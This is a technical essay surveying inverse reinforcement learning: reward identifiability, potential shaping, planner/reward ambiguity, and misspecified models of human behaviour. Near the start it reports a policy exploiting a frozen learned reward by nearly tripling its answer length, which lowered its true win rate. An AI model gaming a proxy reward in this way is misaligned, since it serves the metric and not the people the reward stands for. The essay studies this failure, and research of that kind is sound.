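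PARED doesn't contradict the data processing inequality, because the eight numbers add information from outside the demonstrations. The helpfulness and harmlessness scores come from another model. Wiliński and colleagues tested how much those scores contribute by training directly on their average, with no inference from demonstrations. After fine-tuning, this brought Qwen to 73.8%, below fine-tuning alone, so learning how to weigh the features did matter for Qwen. Gemma reached 75.9%, well above PARED's 61.8%, so for Gemma the raw scores were a better guide than the inferred reward.

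The reward has few enough features that they can be inspected, and one of them was length. The demonstrations averaged 532 tokens, and the discriminator scored longer answers higher. When Wiliński and colleagues froze this reward and optimised Qwen against it after fine-tuning, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens and the win rate fell to 58.1%. The policy's answers scored as more expert-like than the expert's. Refitting the reward as the policy changed kept answers near 648 tokens and produced the 85.8% win rate. Removing length from the features worked almost as well, with win rates of 83.7% for a frozen reward and 84.6% for a refitted one. A fixed reward inferred from demonstrations can therefore still work when optimised, but here someone had to notice that length was a by-product of good answers and remove it.

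## When several rewards explain the same behaviour

Watching the person who turns left out of the bedroom every morning for another ten years wouldn't show whether they want to reach the kettle or just to turn left, because both rewards predict the same behaviour. A reward is identifiable from some kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would single it out. It makes sense to ask first whether a reward is identifiable under the generous assumption that people choose exactly as the algorithm's behavioural model predicts.

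Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) define identifiability precisely in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Let $f$ be the rule that turns a reward into data, such as the policy of a person who has that reward. If the true reward is $R^*$, a learning algorithm with unlimited data can learn only $f(R^*)$, so it may end up with any reward $R$ for which $f(R) = f(R^*)$. These rewards make up the feasible set, and the true reward is identifiable if it is the only member.

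Very many rewards can explain the behaviour of a perfectly rational person. Ng and Russell observed in 2000 that a reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, because every policy is then equally good. A reward of 1 for whatever the person did and 0 for everything else also explains their behaviour.

### A home, a shop and two rewards

Suppose a person is either at home or at the shop, and each hour they either stay or go to the other place. They get a reward of 1 for each hour they stay at home and 0 for anything else, with a discount factor of 0.9. Staying at home forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. From the shop, the best plan is to go home and stay there, which is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.

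Potential shaping changes the reward without changing the best choices. It assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to each state, and adds the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one:

$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Let the potential be 0 at home and 10 at the shop. The totals below assume that the person makes the best choices after the first move.

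| Move | Original reward | Added by shaping | Shaped reward | Original total | Shaped total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Home to shop | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 9 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Stay at the shop | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 | −1 | 8.1 | −1.9 |
| Shop to home | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | −10 | 9 | −1 |

The shaped reward favours the same choices as the original, although it seems to describe someone who loves setting off for the shop and hates coming home. Under both rewards, staying at home beats leaving by 1.9, and going home from the shop beats staying there by 0.9. With the added terms, a person who goes out and comes straight back gains 9 on the way out and loses 0.9 × 10 = 9 on the way back. Someone who never comes back loses 1 an hour, which also adds up to a discounted loss of 9. For any course of behaviour, the added terms cancel except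 for the potential of the starting place, which the person can't change.

### What a noisy chooser gives away

A perfectly rational person with these tastes always stays at home, whether staying is better by 1.9 or by 0.001. Someone who chooses noisily reveals more, because how often they make each choice depends on the size of the difference.

The field mostly uses two models of noisy choice. A Boltzmann-rational person weighs each action by what it would be worth if they chose perfectly afterwards. With a Boltzmann parameter of 1, they stay at home 87% of the time and leave the shop for home 71% of the time. A maximum-entropy agent receives a bonus for spreading its choices and allows for its own future randomness, so its figures are 84% and 67%. Under a reward of zero, both would choose each option half the time, so their behaviour rules out that reward.

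It doesn't rule out potential shaping. The econometricians Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar established this for dynamic discrete choice in 2002, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, did so for the maximum-entropy agent. In a fixed environment, two rewards over states and actions produce the same policy if and only if some potential $\Phi$ satisfies

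$$r_2(s,a) = r_1(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(s')\mid s,a\big] - \Phi(s)$$

for every state and action. Cao and colleagues give a counting argument for why so much stays open. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward consists of $nk$ numbers. The probabilities in each state must sum to one, so a policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, which leaves one unknown per state. The home and shop have four rewards, two observable probabilities and two free potentials. An analyst can choose any value function at all, and exactly one reward will produce both those values and the observed policy. Behaviour shows how attractive an action is compared with the alternatives in the same place, but not how much of the attraction is immediate and how much comes later.

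Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour recently extended the result to continuous states and actions, which would cover the positions and speeds of cars on a slip road. In their version, the reward can also vary freely on events that have zero probability under the observed policy.

As with the drinker's tea and coffee, the logarithm of the policy is always one of the feasible rewards. van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, give a short proof for the maximum-entropy agent, whose value function satisfies $V(s) = \log\sum_a \exp\big(r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\big)$. Set $r(s,a) = \log\pi(a\mid s)$ and guess that $V$ is zero everywhere. Then

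$$\begin{aligned}
\log\sum_a \exp\big(\log\pi(a\mid s) + \gamma\cdot 0\big) &= \log\sum_a \pi(a\mid s) = \log 1 = 0,\\
\text{so } V &= 0 \text{ is the solution, and}\\
\Pr(a\mid s) &= \exp\big(\log\pi(a\mid s) + \gamma\cdot 0 - 0\big) = \pi(a\mid s).
\end{aligned}$$

For the maximum-entropy person, this reward is −0.17 for staying at home, −1.86 for going to the shop, −1.09 for staying there and −0.41 for going home. It is the original reward shaped by the person's value function, so the reward for the present step includes everything the person expects from the future. The person enjoys only being at home, but that is hard to see from these four numbers.

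### When the ambiguity does no harm

An engineer who only wants a good policy may not need the true reward. Skalse and colleagues call the ambiguity harmless when every feasible reward gives the same $g$, where $g$ is whatever the engineer will compute from the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out what this implies for the three standard models of behaviour.

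| Behavioural model | Changes to the reward that leave behaviour the same | What behaviour settles in the same environment |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | Any change that keeps the same actions best in every state | Which policies are best |
| Boltzmann-rational | Potential shaping and redistribution over outcomes | How all policies rank |
| Maximum entropy | Potential shaping and redistribution over outcomes | How all policies rank |

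Redistribution arises when the reward can depend on where an action leads. Suppose a bus reaches the shop nine times in ten and otherwise leaves the person at home. A reward of 1 for arriving and 0 for being left at home averages 0.9 a trip, and so does a reward of 0 for arriving and 9 for being left at home. The person chooses whether to take the bus, not whether it arrives, so only the average affects their behaviour.

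The perfectly rational case requires that the person sometimes take each action that ties for best. This rules out a reward of zero, because every action would then tie and the person would sometimes take each one. Without this condition, behaviour doesn't even determine which policies are best.

Knowing the whole ranking, and not just the best policy, matters when the best option disappears. If someone always takes tea when offered tea, coffee or juice, we can't tell which they would prefer when the tea runs out. If they take tea on most mornings, coffee on some and juice on very few, that suggests they would prefer coffee. Van der Laan and colleagues prove a general version of this for noisy choosers. If a platform removes an option or a hospital restricts a menu of treatments, all feasible rewards give the same prediction of how the person would choose from what remains, and of how much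 better or worse off they would be than before. The person's total before or after the change differs between rewards, but by the same amount for every policy, so the difference cancels out of any comparison.

### When discounting or the world changes

The main reason to infer a reward is to use it in new circumstances. Cao and colleagues connect this to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people's decision rules change when government policy changes, so a forecaster who has only fitted the old rules will mispredict the new behaviour. The forecaster needs to know what people want, so ambiguity about their rewards matters here.

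Suppose a machine learns the shaped reward from the home and shop, then plans with a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.9. Under the original reward it should still stay at home, for a total of 2. Under the shaped reward, staying at home is also worth 2, but going to the shop and staying there is worth 9 − 0.5 × 2 = 8, so the machine will do that instead. The added terms cancel only at the discount factor they were designed for. At any other factor $\gamma'$ they add a bonus of $(0.9 - \gamma')\,\Phi(s')$ on each step, which here is 4 for every hour that ends at the shop.

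A small change in discounting can change the machine's behaviour if the potential is large. At a discount factor of 0.89, a potential of 10 leaves a bonus of only 0.1, and the machine stays at home. A potential of 200 fits the original behaviour just as well, but it leaves a bonus of 2, which is more than the reward of 1 for staying at home, so the machine no longer stays. Skalse and Abate prove in general that if the discount factor changes at all, and actions make any difference to what happens next, the feasible set contains rewards that rank policies as differently as any two rewards can.

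Skalse and colleagues also prove that wherever the dynamics (the probabilities of where each action leads) differ, a reward that fits the old behaviour can have any average in the new environment. If the bus now reaches the shop only half the time, the reward of 1 for arriving averages 0.5 a trip, while the reward of 9 for being left behind averages 4.5. A machine with the second reward will get a higher average reward from taking the bus as the bus becomes less reliable.

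Potential shaping alone causes no trouble here if the machine works out the reward from where the person ends up. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that this shaping preserves the best policies under any dynamics. But a machine that stores one number per action has already averaged over the old outcomes. If the road to the shop is closed and setting off now leaves the person at home, such a machine would still count 9 for every attempt and would keep trying the closed road.

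These worst-case theorems establish that the feasible set contains terrible rewards, not that algorithms tend to return them, and it would be odd for an algorithm to assign a shop a potential of 200. Skalse and Abate grant that if the true reward is probably simple and the algorithm is biased towards simple rewards, the learned reward may well be close to the true one. Still, some misleading rewards can easily arise, such as the logarithm of a cloned policy, which still favours left turns after somebody has moved the kettle.

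### Ways to narrow the set, and what they cost

The most natural remedy is to watch people in more than one situation. Cao and colleagues prove that two noisy choosers with the same reward can be enough to recover it, up to an added constant, if they differ in their discount factors or in how their actions affect the world. For example, a second person might also like staying at home but discount at 0.5. The original reward predicts that they will mostly be at home and the shaped reward predicts that they will mostly be at the shop, so seeing where they spend their time rules out one of the two. In the home and shop example, any two different discount factors rule out every potential except one that is equal in both places. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact condition for when two experts suffice, and related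 results for three. The constant always remains, because adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change anyone's behaviour.

The method requires two people with the same reward, which is a strong assumption. It also requires their discount factors, and van der Laan and colleagues note that inferring these from choices takes further assumptions. The situations must also differ enough. A potential of 10 on the shop appears as a bonus of 4 an hour in someone who discounts at 0.5, but as 0.1 in someone who discounts at 0.89, and a bonus that small could easily go undetected in a finite record. Cao and colleagues make the same point in terms of linear algebra, noting that the equations may have a unique solution and still magnify small errors in the estimated policies.

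In 2017, Kareem Amin, Nan Jiang and Satinder Singh studied one demonstrator performing repeated tasks in a series of environments. According to Cao and colleagues' summary, suitably chosen environments determine a reward that depends only on the state, except for an added constant and a scale factor. The scale cannot be determined because a perfectly rational person behaves the same if every reward doubles. Using one person avoids the question of whether two people want the same thing, but someone has to design the tasks and be able to set them.

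Econometricians usually fix the potentials with an anchor action, an action in each state whose reward the analyst already knows. In John Rust's 1987 model of a bus company deciding when to replace engines, the anchor is replacement, since the price of an engine is no mystery. Kang sets out the steps by which Magnac and Thesmar's method recovers everything else:

1. The choice frequencies show how much better or worse each action is than the anchor, counting all later consequences.
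2. The anchor's known reward gives an equation for the value of every state, and the equation has only one solution.
3. Subtracting the discounted value of what comes next from each action's total leaves its immediate reward.

In the home and shop example, if the analyst assumes that travelling is worth 0 in both directions, the method recovers the original reward, because the assumption is true of it. If the analyst instead assumes that staying put is worth 0 in both places, the method returns −10 for leaving home and +9 for going back, and this reward also fits the behaviour perfectly. Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. That seems right as long as the analyst uses the reward only in the environment where they inferred it. In a new environment, the anchor becomes a factual claim about the person that their behaviour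 can't confirm. Van der Laan and colleagues relax the requirement, so that the analyst needs to know only the average reward over some mix of actions in each state. This could come from separate data in which somebody observed rewards directly.

Other remedies restrict the form of the reward, commonly by making it depend only on the state and not on the action. AIRL, an adversarial imitation method, relies on this restriction. Kang shows that AIRL then recovers the true reward up to a constant, provided that the same action in the same state always has the same outcome, the available moves connect the states sufficiently, and training reaches its exact optimum. The guarantee requires all three conditions, but actions in traffic have uncertain outcomes, and real training runs rarely reach an exact optimum.

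Behaviour can at least sometimes refute the restriction. If only the place mattered, the maximum-entropy person would be as likely to stay when at home as to go home when at the shop, because in both cases they are choosing between being at home next and being at the shop next. They stay at home 84% of the time but go home from the shop 67% of the time, so no reward that depends only on place fits.

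Choosing the sparsest reward means assuming that the person cares about few things. Skalse and Abate point out that if a reward is non-zero for only one transition, potential shaping can't turn it into another such reward, and their impossibility result for new discount factors no longer applies. In the home and shop example, the original reward is non-zero for one move out of four and the shaped reward for all four, so choosing the sparser one gives the right answer. It does so because the person in the example enjoys only one thing. For someone who mildly enjoys both home and the shop, the same method would choose a reward they don't have. Anyone who relies on sparsity needs some reason to believe that the true reward is sparse, and the person's behaviour may not provide one.

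Skalse and colleagues prefer to describe the ambiguity rather than assume it away. They follow the economist Charles Manski, who argued for reporting everything the data and credible assumptions allow, even when that is a range. A learner would then keep the whole feasible set of rewards and check whether they all favour the same decision. In the home and shop example, they all favour staying at home at a discount factor of 0.9. At 0.5, some favour moving to the shop, and the learner can at least report that the answer is uncertain. The drawback is that such a learner will often have no answer in new environments, where people most want its help. Combining kinds of evidence shrinks the set only if their ambiguities differ, and Skalse and colleagues find that in a fixed environment most kinds have similar ambiguities.

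I expect practical systems to combine these remedies. Of these, only data from varied situations gets its extra information from the person's own behaviour.

### When the beliefs are unknown too

An observer who knows an agent's goals exactly may still be unable to predict its behaviour in new conditions, because its choices also depend on its beliefs. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derive bounds for this case. They assume that the observer sees the agent's decisions, the circumstances and the resulting utility, and that the agent chooses whatever it believes will give the highest expected utility. They also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where the observer watched it.

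Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B, for patients whose blood pressure is either normal or raised. A good outcome scores 1 and a bad one 0. In the observed environment, 40% of patients have normal blood pressure. Treatment B succeeds in all of these patients and treatment A in half. The hospital then wants to use the system for patients who also take a drug that makes everyone's blood pressure normal.

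For the 40% whose blood pressure was normal anyway, the drug changes nothing, so the observer can read the agent's expectations from the record. For the other 60%, nobody has seen how the treatments work at normal blood pressure, so the agent may believe anything. Its expected score for treatment B could be anywhere from 0.4, if it thinks B would fail for all of them, to 1, if it thinks B would work for all of them. For treatment A the range is 0.2 to 0.8. The agent's preference for B over A is between 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues give two complete models of the world that match every observation. An agent with the first expects 0.8 from B and 0.2 from A, and an agent with the second expects 0.4 from B and 0.8 from A.

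Under their theorem, an observer can rule out a decision in a case like this one exactly when the lowest score the agent could expect from some alternative is higher than the highest score it could expect from that decision. Otherwise, there are always two models that fit the same data but imply different choices, so better analysis of the same behaviour would not help. The bounds on these scores tighten as the new conditions become more familiar. If 90% of the observed patients had had normal blood pressure, the data would leave the agent's beliefs open for only the other 10%. An observer could then rule out treatment A if B's successes among patients with normal blood pressure exceeded A's by more than 10% of all patients.

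## Separating what people want from the mistakes they make

Suppose someone likes tea. After a good night's sleep they make it, but after a bad night they pick up the wrong tin and make coffee. A learner that knew exactly how this person turns wants into actions would still face the ambiguity of potential shaping. In practice nobody has that knowledge, and a learner that has to infer both the wants and the mistakes faces much more ambiguity.

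### One record, five explanations

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) describes this problem as having two unknowns, the reward function $R$ and the planner $p$. The planner is a rule that takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all of the person's skill, bias and confusion. A pair $(p, R)$ explains a policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. At least five pairs explain the tea drinker's policy.

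| Explanation | Reward | How the person chooses | What a machine maximising that reward would serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes slips | 1 for tea | The better drink after a good night, the worse one after a bad night | Tea every morning |
| Always right | 1 for tea after a good night, 1 for coffee after a bad one | Always the better drink | Tea after good nights, coffee after bad ones |
| Always wrong | −1 for tea after a good night, −1 for coffee after a bad one | Always the worse drink | Coffee after good nights, tea after bad ones |
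| Indifferent | 0 for everything | The same drinks whatever the rewards are | Anything |
| Makes slips, reversed | −1 for tea | The worse drink after a good night, the better one after a bad night | Coffee every morning |

All five predict the same drink every morning, so a longer record can't distinguish them. Mindermann and Armstrong prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can return the same policy for every reward function.

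Watching people in several environments narrows the set of shaped rewards, but it can't distinguish a planner $p$ and reward function $R$ from their reversed versions. Let $-p$ be the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, so that $-p(R) = p(-R)$. Then $-p(-R) = p(R)$, so the pair $(-p, -R)$ predicts the same behaviour as $(p, R)$ in every environment.

The cost of choosing the wrong explanation can be high. The regret of a policy is the value it loses compared with the best policy. If the true reward is $R$, a machine's policy $\pi$ has the regret in the first bracket below, and if the true reward is $-R$, it has the regret in the second:

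$$\big[\max V_R - V_R^{\pi}\big] + \big[V_R^{\pi} - \min V_R\big] = \max V_R - \min V_R$$

The sum doesn't depend on $\pi$, so under at least one of the two rewards the machine loses at least half of the difference between the best and worst outcomes. A machine that always serves tea loses nothing under one reward and the whole difference under the other, while a machine that serves tea half the time loses half under either. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a similar theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which says that for every policy there is some reward under which its regret is at least half of the maximum possible.

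### Whether the simplest explanation is the right one

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Mindermann and Armstrong test whether it would work here, measuring complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given pair. Their argument has three steps:

1. Running a planner on its reward produces the policy, so no pair that explains the policy can be much simpler than the policy itself.
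2. A few lines of code turn the policy into the "always right", "always wrong" or "indifferent" pair. For example, the code can assign a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and tell the planner to choose the highest reward. These three pairs are therefore almost as simple as any pair can be.
3. The pair that people would consider reasonable is considerably more complex.

They prove the first two steps for any programming language that can express these operations briefly. They conjecture the third and support it with informal evidence. One example is anchoring, a bias in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, changes what that person will pay for goods. A full account of anchoring would have to specify its size for each person and product, including why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as irrational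 also vary between cultures, and sometimes with the order of the questions. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple account of human rationality without finding one.

This evidence shows that the reasonable pair is complex, but the third step needs a stronger claim. Human behaviour is complex too, so every program that generates it must be long. The shortest such program might work by representing what people want and how they go wrong. In that case the three degenerate pairs would need a little extra code, and under a standard simplicity prior each extra bit halves a pair's probability. An extra 20 bits would make a pair about a million times less likely, so the degenerate pairs could be almost as simple as the reasonable one and still be far less probable.

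A better argument for the third step is that the reasonable pair contains information about how much worse off each mistake leaves the person, whereas the "always right" pair implies that the person never makes mistakes. If no simple calculation can recover this information from behaviour, the reasonable pair has to be longer than the behaviour alone requires. Nobody has found such a calculation, which is some evidence that none exists.

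The reversed pair is a problem even if the third step is false. A program that picks the highest reward is about as long as one that picks the lowest, and "1 for tea" is about as long as "−1 for tea". Simplicity therefore can't reliably distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

One could also question the assumption that behaviour comes from a reward and a planner. This is a way of describing people, and the brain may not divide into these two parts. But if it doesn't, favouring the simplest explanation is even less likely to produce the right division, and somebody will have to decide which parts of a person's decision-making a machine should respect and which it should correct.

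### Assumptions that break the tie

Mindermann and Armstrong point out that people regularly judge each other to be irrational, and often agree, so people must share assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour alone. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a small number will be enough for a machine to learn what people want.

Some of the bad explanations are easy to exclude. Assuming that people do better than chance at getting what they want excludes the "always wrong" and reversed pairs, and assuming that people want something excludes the indifferent pair. Excluding "always right" requires assuming something about when people make mistakes, such as that tiredness causes them. But a learner could still combine the rejected explanations, for example by treating someone as perfectly rational on weekdays and indifferent at weekends. It is an open question how many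 assumptions are needed to exclude all such combinations.

An assumption can also turn ordinary behaviour into evidence about mistakes. Suppose someone makes coffee, tastes it, pours it down the sink and makes tea. On its own, this behaviour is consistent with a reward for making coffee and pouring it away. But if the learner assumes that people try to undo their mistakes, it can infer that making the coffee was a mistake.

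*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario. In the optimistic one, programmers label a few examples of biases and preferences, and the learner can then interpret everything else people have written on the subject, from psychology papers to fiction. Without the labels, a statement like "I picked up the wrong tin" is just one more action to explain. In the pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate, so the learner does well near its labelled examples but makes large errors elsewhere. Armstrong has argued, for instance, that anchoring is formally very close to a taste.

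Language models can now explain why picking up the wrong tin is a mistake, which is evidence for the optimistic scenario in familiar cases. This is weaker evidence about unfamiliar cases, where people disagree with each other and there are few labels to check against.

In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. Someone might watch television every evening but approve of a plan in which they exercise. If their preferences are the same in both cases, the difference must come from bias. The comparison might reduce the number of labels a learner needs, but it can't detect a bias that affects action and approval equally. It also doesn't show whether the action or the approval is biased, since people sometimes approve of whatever sounds respectable.

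### How a wrong model misreads people

Most practical methods assume one behavioural model, usually Boltzmann rationality, and fit only the reward instead of searching over planners. The danger is misspecification, a mismatch between the assumed model and how people behave. Steinhardt and Evans describe several ways this leads to wrong conclusions about what people value.

A learner can mistake what a person wants if it misjudges what they know. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes they knew it was closed will infer that they wanted a walk. If someone takes a drug widely known to be ineffective, they may believe that it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects. Each possibility implies something different about their preferences. Forgetting causes a similar problem, because a learner that observes someone repeatedly resetting their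 passwords may infer that they want to keep changing them.

A learner can also misjudge a person's options, as with the driver stuck behind a lorry because the next lane was full. Skalse and Abate (2024) report that Freedman and colleagues found such errors to be catastrophic in some cases. It may be unclear what counts as a choice. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a video in which someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. A program that labels this blow as an action is already treating it as evidence of the pilot's values. People who know that a robot is learning from them may also exaggerate their actions to teach it.

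Procrastination shows how a wrong model can lead to high confidence in a false conclusion. Suppose Alice has nine days to write a paper. Doing the work has a utility of −1 for her, and she gets a reward $R$ the day after she does it. Someone who discounts at a constant rate would write the paper on the first day or never. If doing the work today is worth a positive amount, doing it tomorrow is worth that amount times the discount factor $\gamma$, which is less.

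Many people's choices seem closer to hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of anything $t$ days away by $1 + kt$. Let $k = 1$ and $R = 2.4$. Writing the paper today is worth −1 + 2.4/2 = 0.2 to Alice, and writing it tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.4/3 = 0.3, so she plans to write it tomorrow. When tomorrow comes, she makes the same calculation and puts it off again. On the last day she can't postpone it, and 0.2 is better than nothing, so she writes the paper.

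Steinhardt and Evans simulated a similar nine-day case. After Alice had waited six days, a learner that assumed she was rational apart from random noise assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finished it on the last day, the learner's estimate of $R$ rose to just above its starting value, because it attributed the whole sequence to noise. A second learner, which allowed for hyperbolic discounting, never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

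Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman developed this approach in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), with algorithms that infer an agent's preferences together with its false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. When they gave human subjects the same observations, the subjects also explained choices by systematic errors. This fits Mindermann and Armstrong's claim that people share assumptions about irrationality.

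Long-term plans are difficult for a different reason. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring work predicts their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal could be right every time, but a few small errors elsewhere would bring its accuracy below 99%, and a learner that optimises only for prediction would choose the wrong model. Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that the correct model would also predict finer details, such as how the person goes about the work. They reply that simple models have sometimes outperformed more realistic ones, and cite language models that treated text as a sequence of words and ignored grammar. That example is dated, since large neural networks now predict text far better than those models did, but the concern about small errors still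 applies.

The available data make this problem worse. Internet companies have short records of very many people, but rarely follow one person through a whole plan. Even a long record may show a student reading course notes online but leave out the exam and the job that the reading was for.

### Inferring beliefs and preferences together

Economists face the same problem when they try to infer both what people want and what they expect to happen. The behaviour of the person who moves between home and the shop didn't determine their rewards even when the analyst knew their discount factor and their beliefs about where each move leads, and now the analyst doesn't know those either. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys how economists and computer scientists deal with this.

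The most common approach is to assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. The analyst can then estimate those beliefs from what actually happens. Rawat and Rust note that IRL methods that learn directly from recorded outcomes also make this assumption, usually without stating it.

If the reward is known, the analyst can instead infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. They inferred what the players believed about their chances from the direction of their serves, and argued that distorted beliefs explained the players' suboptimal choices. This works because almost nobody doubts that a professional wants to win, but few situations in ordinary life have such an obvious reward.

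When neither beliefs nor rewards are known, economists look for something they can assume affects one but not the other. This assumption is called an exclusion restriction. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) reviews a study of competing restaurant chains that used one, together with reliable estimates of beliefs in a few situations, to recover both beliefs and profits. The study found that Burger King's beliefs were biased, and that an analyst who assumed those beliefs were accurate would have substantially underestimated the effect of competition. This makes sense, because a chain that opens beside a rival by mistake looks like one that doesn't mind having rivals. The review also describes how An, Hu and Xiao (2021) recover beliefs in problems with a fixed end date by assuming that rewards and beliefs stay the same over time. For problems with no end date, they assume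 that people have accurate beliefs about at least one part of the situation.

The newest work allows for people who could learn more but find it costly. Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models*, study people who weigh the benefit of better information against the effort of getting it. If option $j$ has payoff $v_j$ and information costs $\lambda$ per unit, such a person chooses $j$ with probability

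$$P_j = \frac{P_j^0 \exp(v_j/\lambda)}{\sum_{\ell} P_{\ell}^0 \exp(v_{\ell}/\lambda)}$$

where $P_j^0$ is how often they would choose $j$ on average if their beliefs about the payoffs were right. Beliefs therefore give some options a head start. If every option has the same head start, the formula reduces to Boltzmann rationality with parameter $1/\lambda$.

Suppose a flatmate puts the tea and coffee tins back in either order, and reading the labels takes effort. Tea is worth 1 to the drinker, coffee is worth 0, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The drinker thinks there is a 70% chance the tea is on the left, which gives $P^0 = 0.76$ for the left tin. They make tea 96% of the time when it is on the left, but only 70% of the time when it is on the right. An analyst who saw only the mornings when the tea was on the right, and assumed the drinker had no false beliefs, would estimate tea's advantage over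 coffee at 0.42 instead of 1.

The analyst can infer more from seeing both kinds of morning. The log-odds of reaching left are 3.17 when the tea is on the left and −0.83 when it is on the right. The head start raises both by the same amount, so half the difference between them, 2, is tea's advantage divided by $\lambda$. Their average, 1.17, is the head start. The analyst can use these two numbers to work out the 70% belief.

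This calculation requires the analyst to assume that the position of the tins affects what the drinker believes but not what they enjoy (an exclusion restriction). Without that assumption, exactly the same choices could come from a Boltzmann-rational drinker who always knew where the tea was but got an extra 0.58 of pleasure from reaching left.

Kristensen and Zhu prove much more general results of this kind. With enough variation in the observed circumstances, an analyst can recover the systematic part of people's payoffs without knowing their beliefs or assuming that those beliefs are correct. If people differ only in ways the analyst can observe, the analyst can recover their beliefs as well. If they also differ in unobserved ways, recovering their beliefs requires the assumption that those beliefs are not too far from the truth. All these results assume that people choose optimally how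 much attention to give, which is a strong claim about human planning. Rawat and Rust say that there is still relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who fall short of that standard, or on telling whether they do so because of false beliefs or poor optimisation.

### How wrong a model can be

No behavioural model will be exactly right, so it matters how much error a method can tolerate. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) works this out for the standard models. It considers a learner that has unlimited data and returns a reward under which its assumed model would produce the observed behaviour. The model is robust to an error if every reward the learner could return agrees with the true one. Two rewards agree if they have the same best policies or, by a stricter standard, if they rank all policies in the same order.

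| Assumed model | Errors it tolerates if only the best policies matter | Errors it tolerates if the whole ranking matters |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | None | None; even a correct model doesn't determine the ranking |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong Boltzmann parameter |
| Maximum entropy | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong weight on the entropy bonus |

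The perfectly rational model is the most fragile because it assumes people never make mistakes. If someone makes tea on 99 mornings and coffee on one, the model can explain the coffee only by assigning it exactly the same value as tea.

A wrong Boltzmann parameter does little damage because it only multiplies every reward by the same amount, which doesn't change the ranking. Other errors can change it. Suppose someone likes tea best, then juice, then coffee, but the coffee tin looks like the tea tin, so they make tea on 60% of mornings, coffee on 30% and juice on 10%. A Boltzmann learner will correctly rank tea first but will rank coffee above juice. A machine with this reward will serve the right drink while there is tea, but when the tea runs out it will serve coffee instead of juice. Alice is a harder case. On most days the action she takes most often is to wait, when the best action is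 to work, so the learner can get even the best policy wrong.

Skalse and Abate also prove that none of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor, or to wrong beliefs about where actions lead, even if only the best policies matter. The result extends to any model in which potential shaping doesn't affect behaviour, as long as actions have some effect on what happens next. They find the discounting result surprising because researchers often choose the discount factor fairly arbitrarily.

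For example, someone might choose between coffee now, worth 1, and tea one step later, worth 1.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting for the tea is worth 1.35, which is better by 0.35. A learner that knows coffee is worth 1 but assumes a discount factor of 0.5 will infer that tea is worth 2.7 to explain the same margin. If it can then serve either two coffees or one tea immediately, it will serve the tea, although the person would get 2 from the coffees and only 1.5 from the tea. Wrong assumptions about outcomes cause similar errors. If someone takes a bus that nearly always arrives, a learner that assumes it breaks down half the time will overestimate how much they want to get to the shop.

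These theorems set a strict standard by requiring exact agreement. Skalse and Abate say that if the assumed discount factor and dynamics are nearly right, the best policies will presumably be similar to the true ones. In a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they instead measured the distance between rewards and concluded that even very mild misspecification can cause very large errors.

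Hong, Bhatia and Dragan reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022). They agree that someone could construct tiny errors in a model of behaviour that lead to arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But they identify conditions under which the reward error is at most proportional to the model error, so improving the model tightens the bound on the reward error. Their tests on simulated and human data support this.

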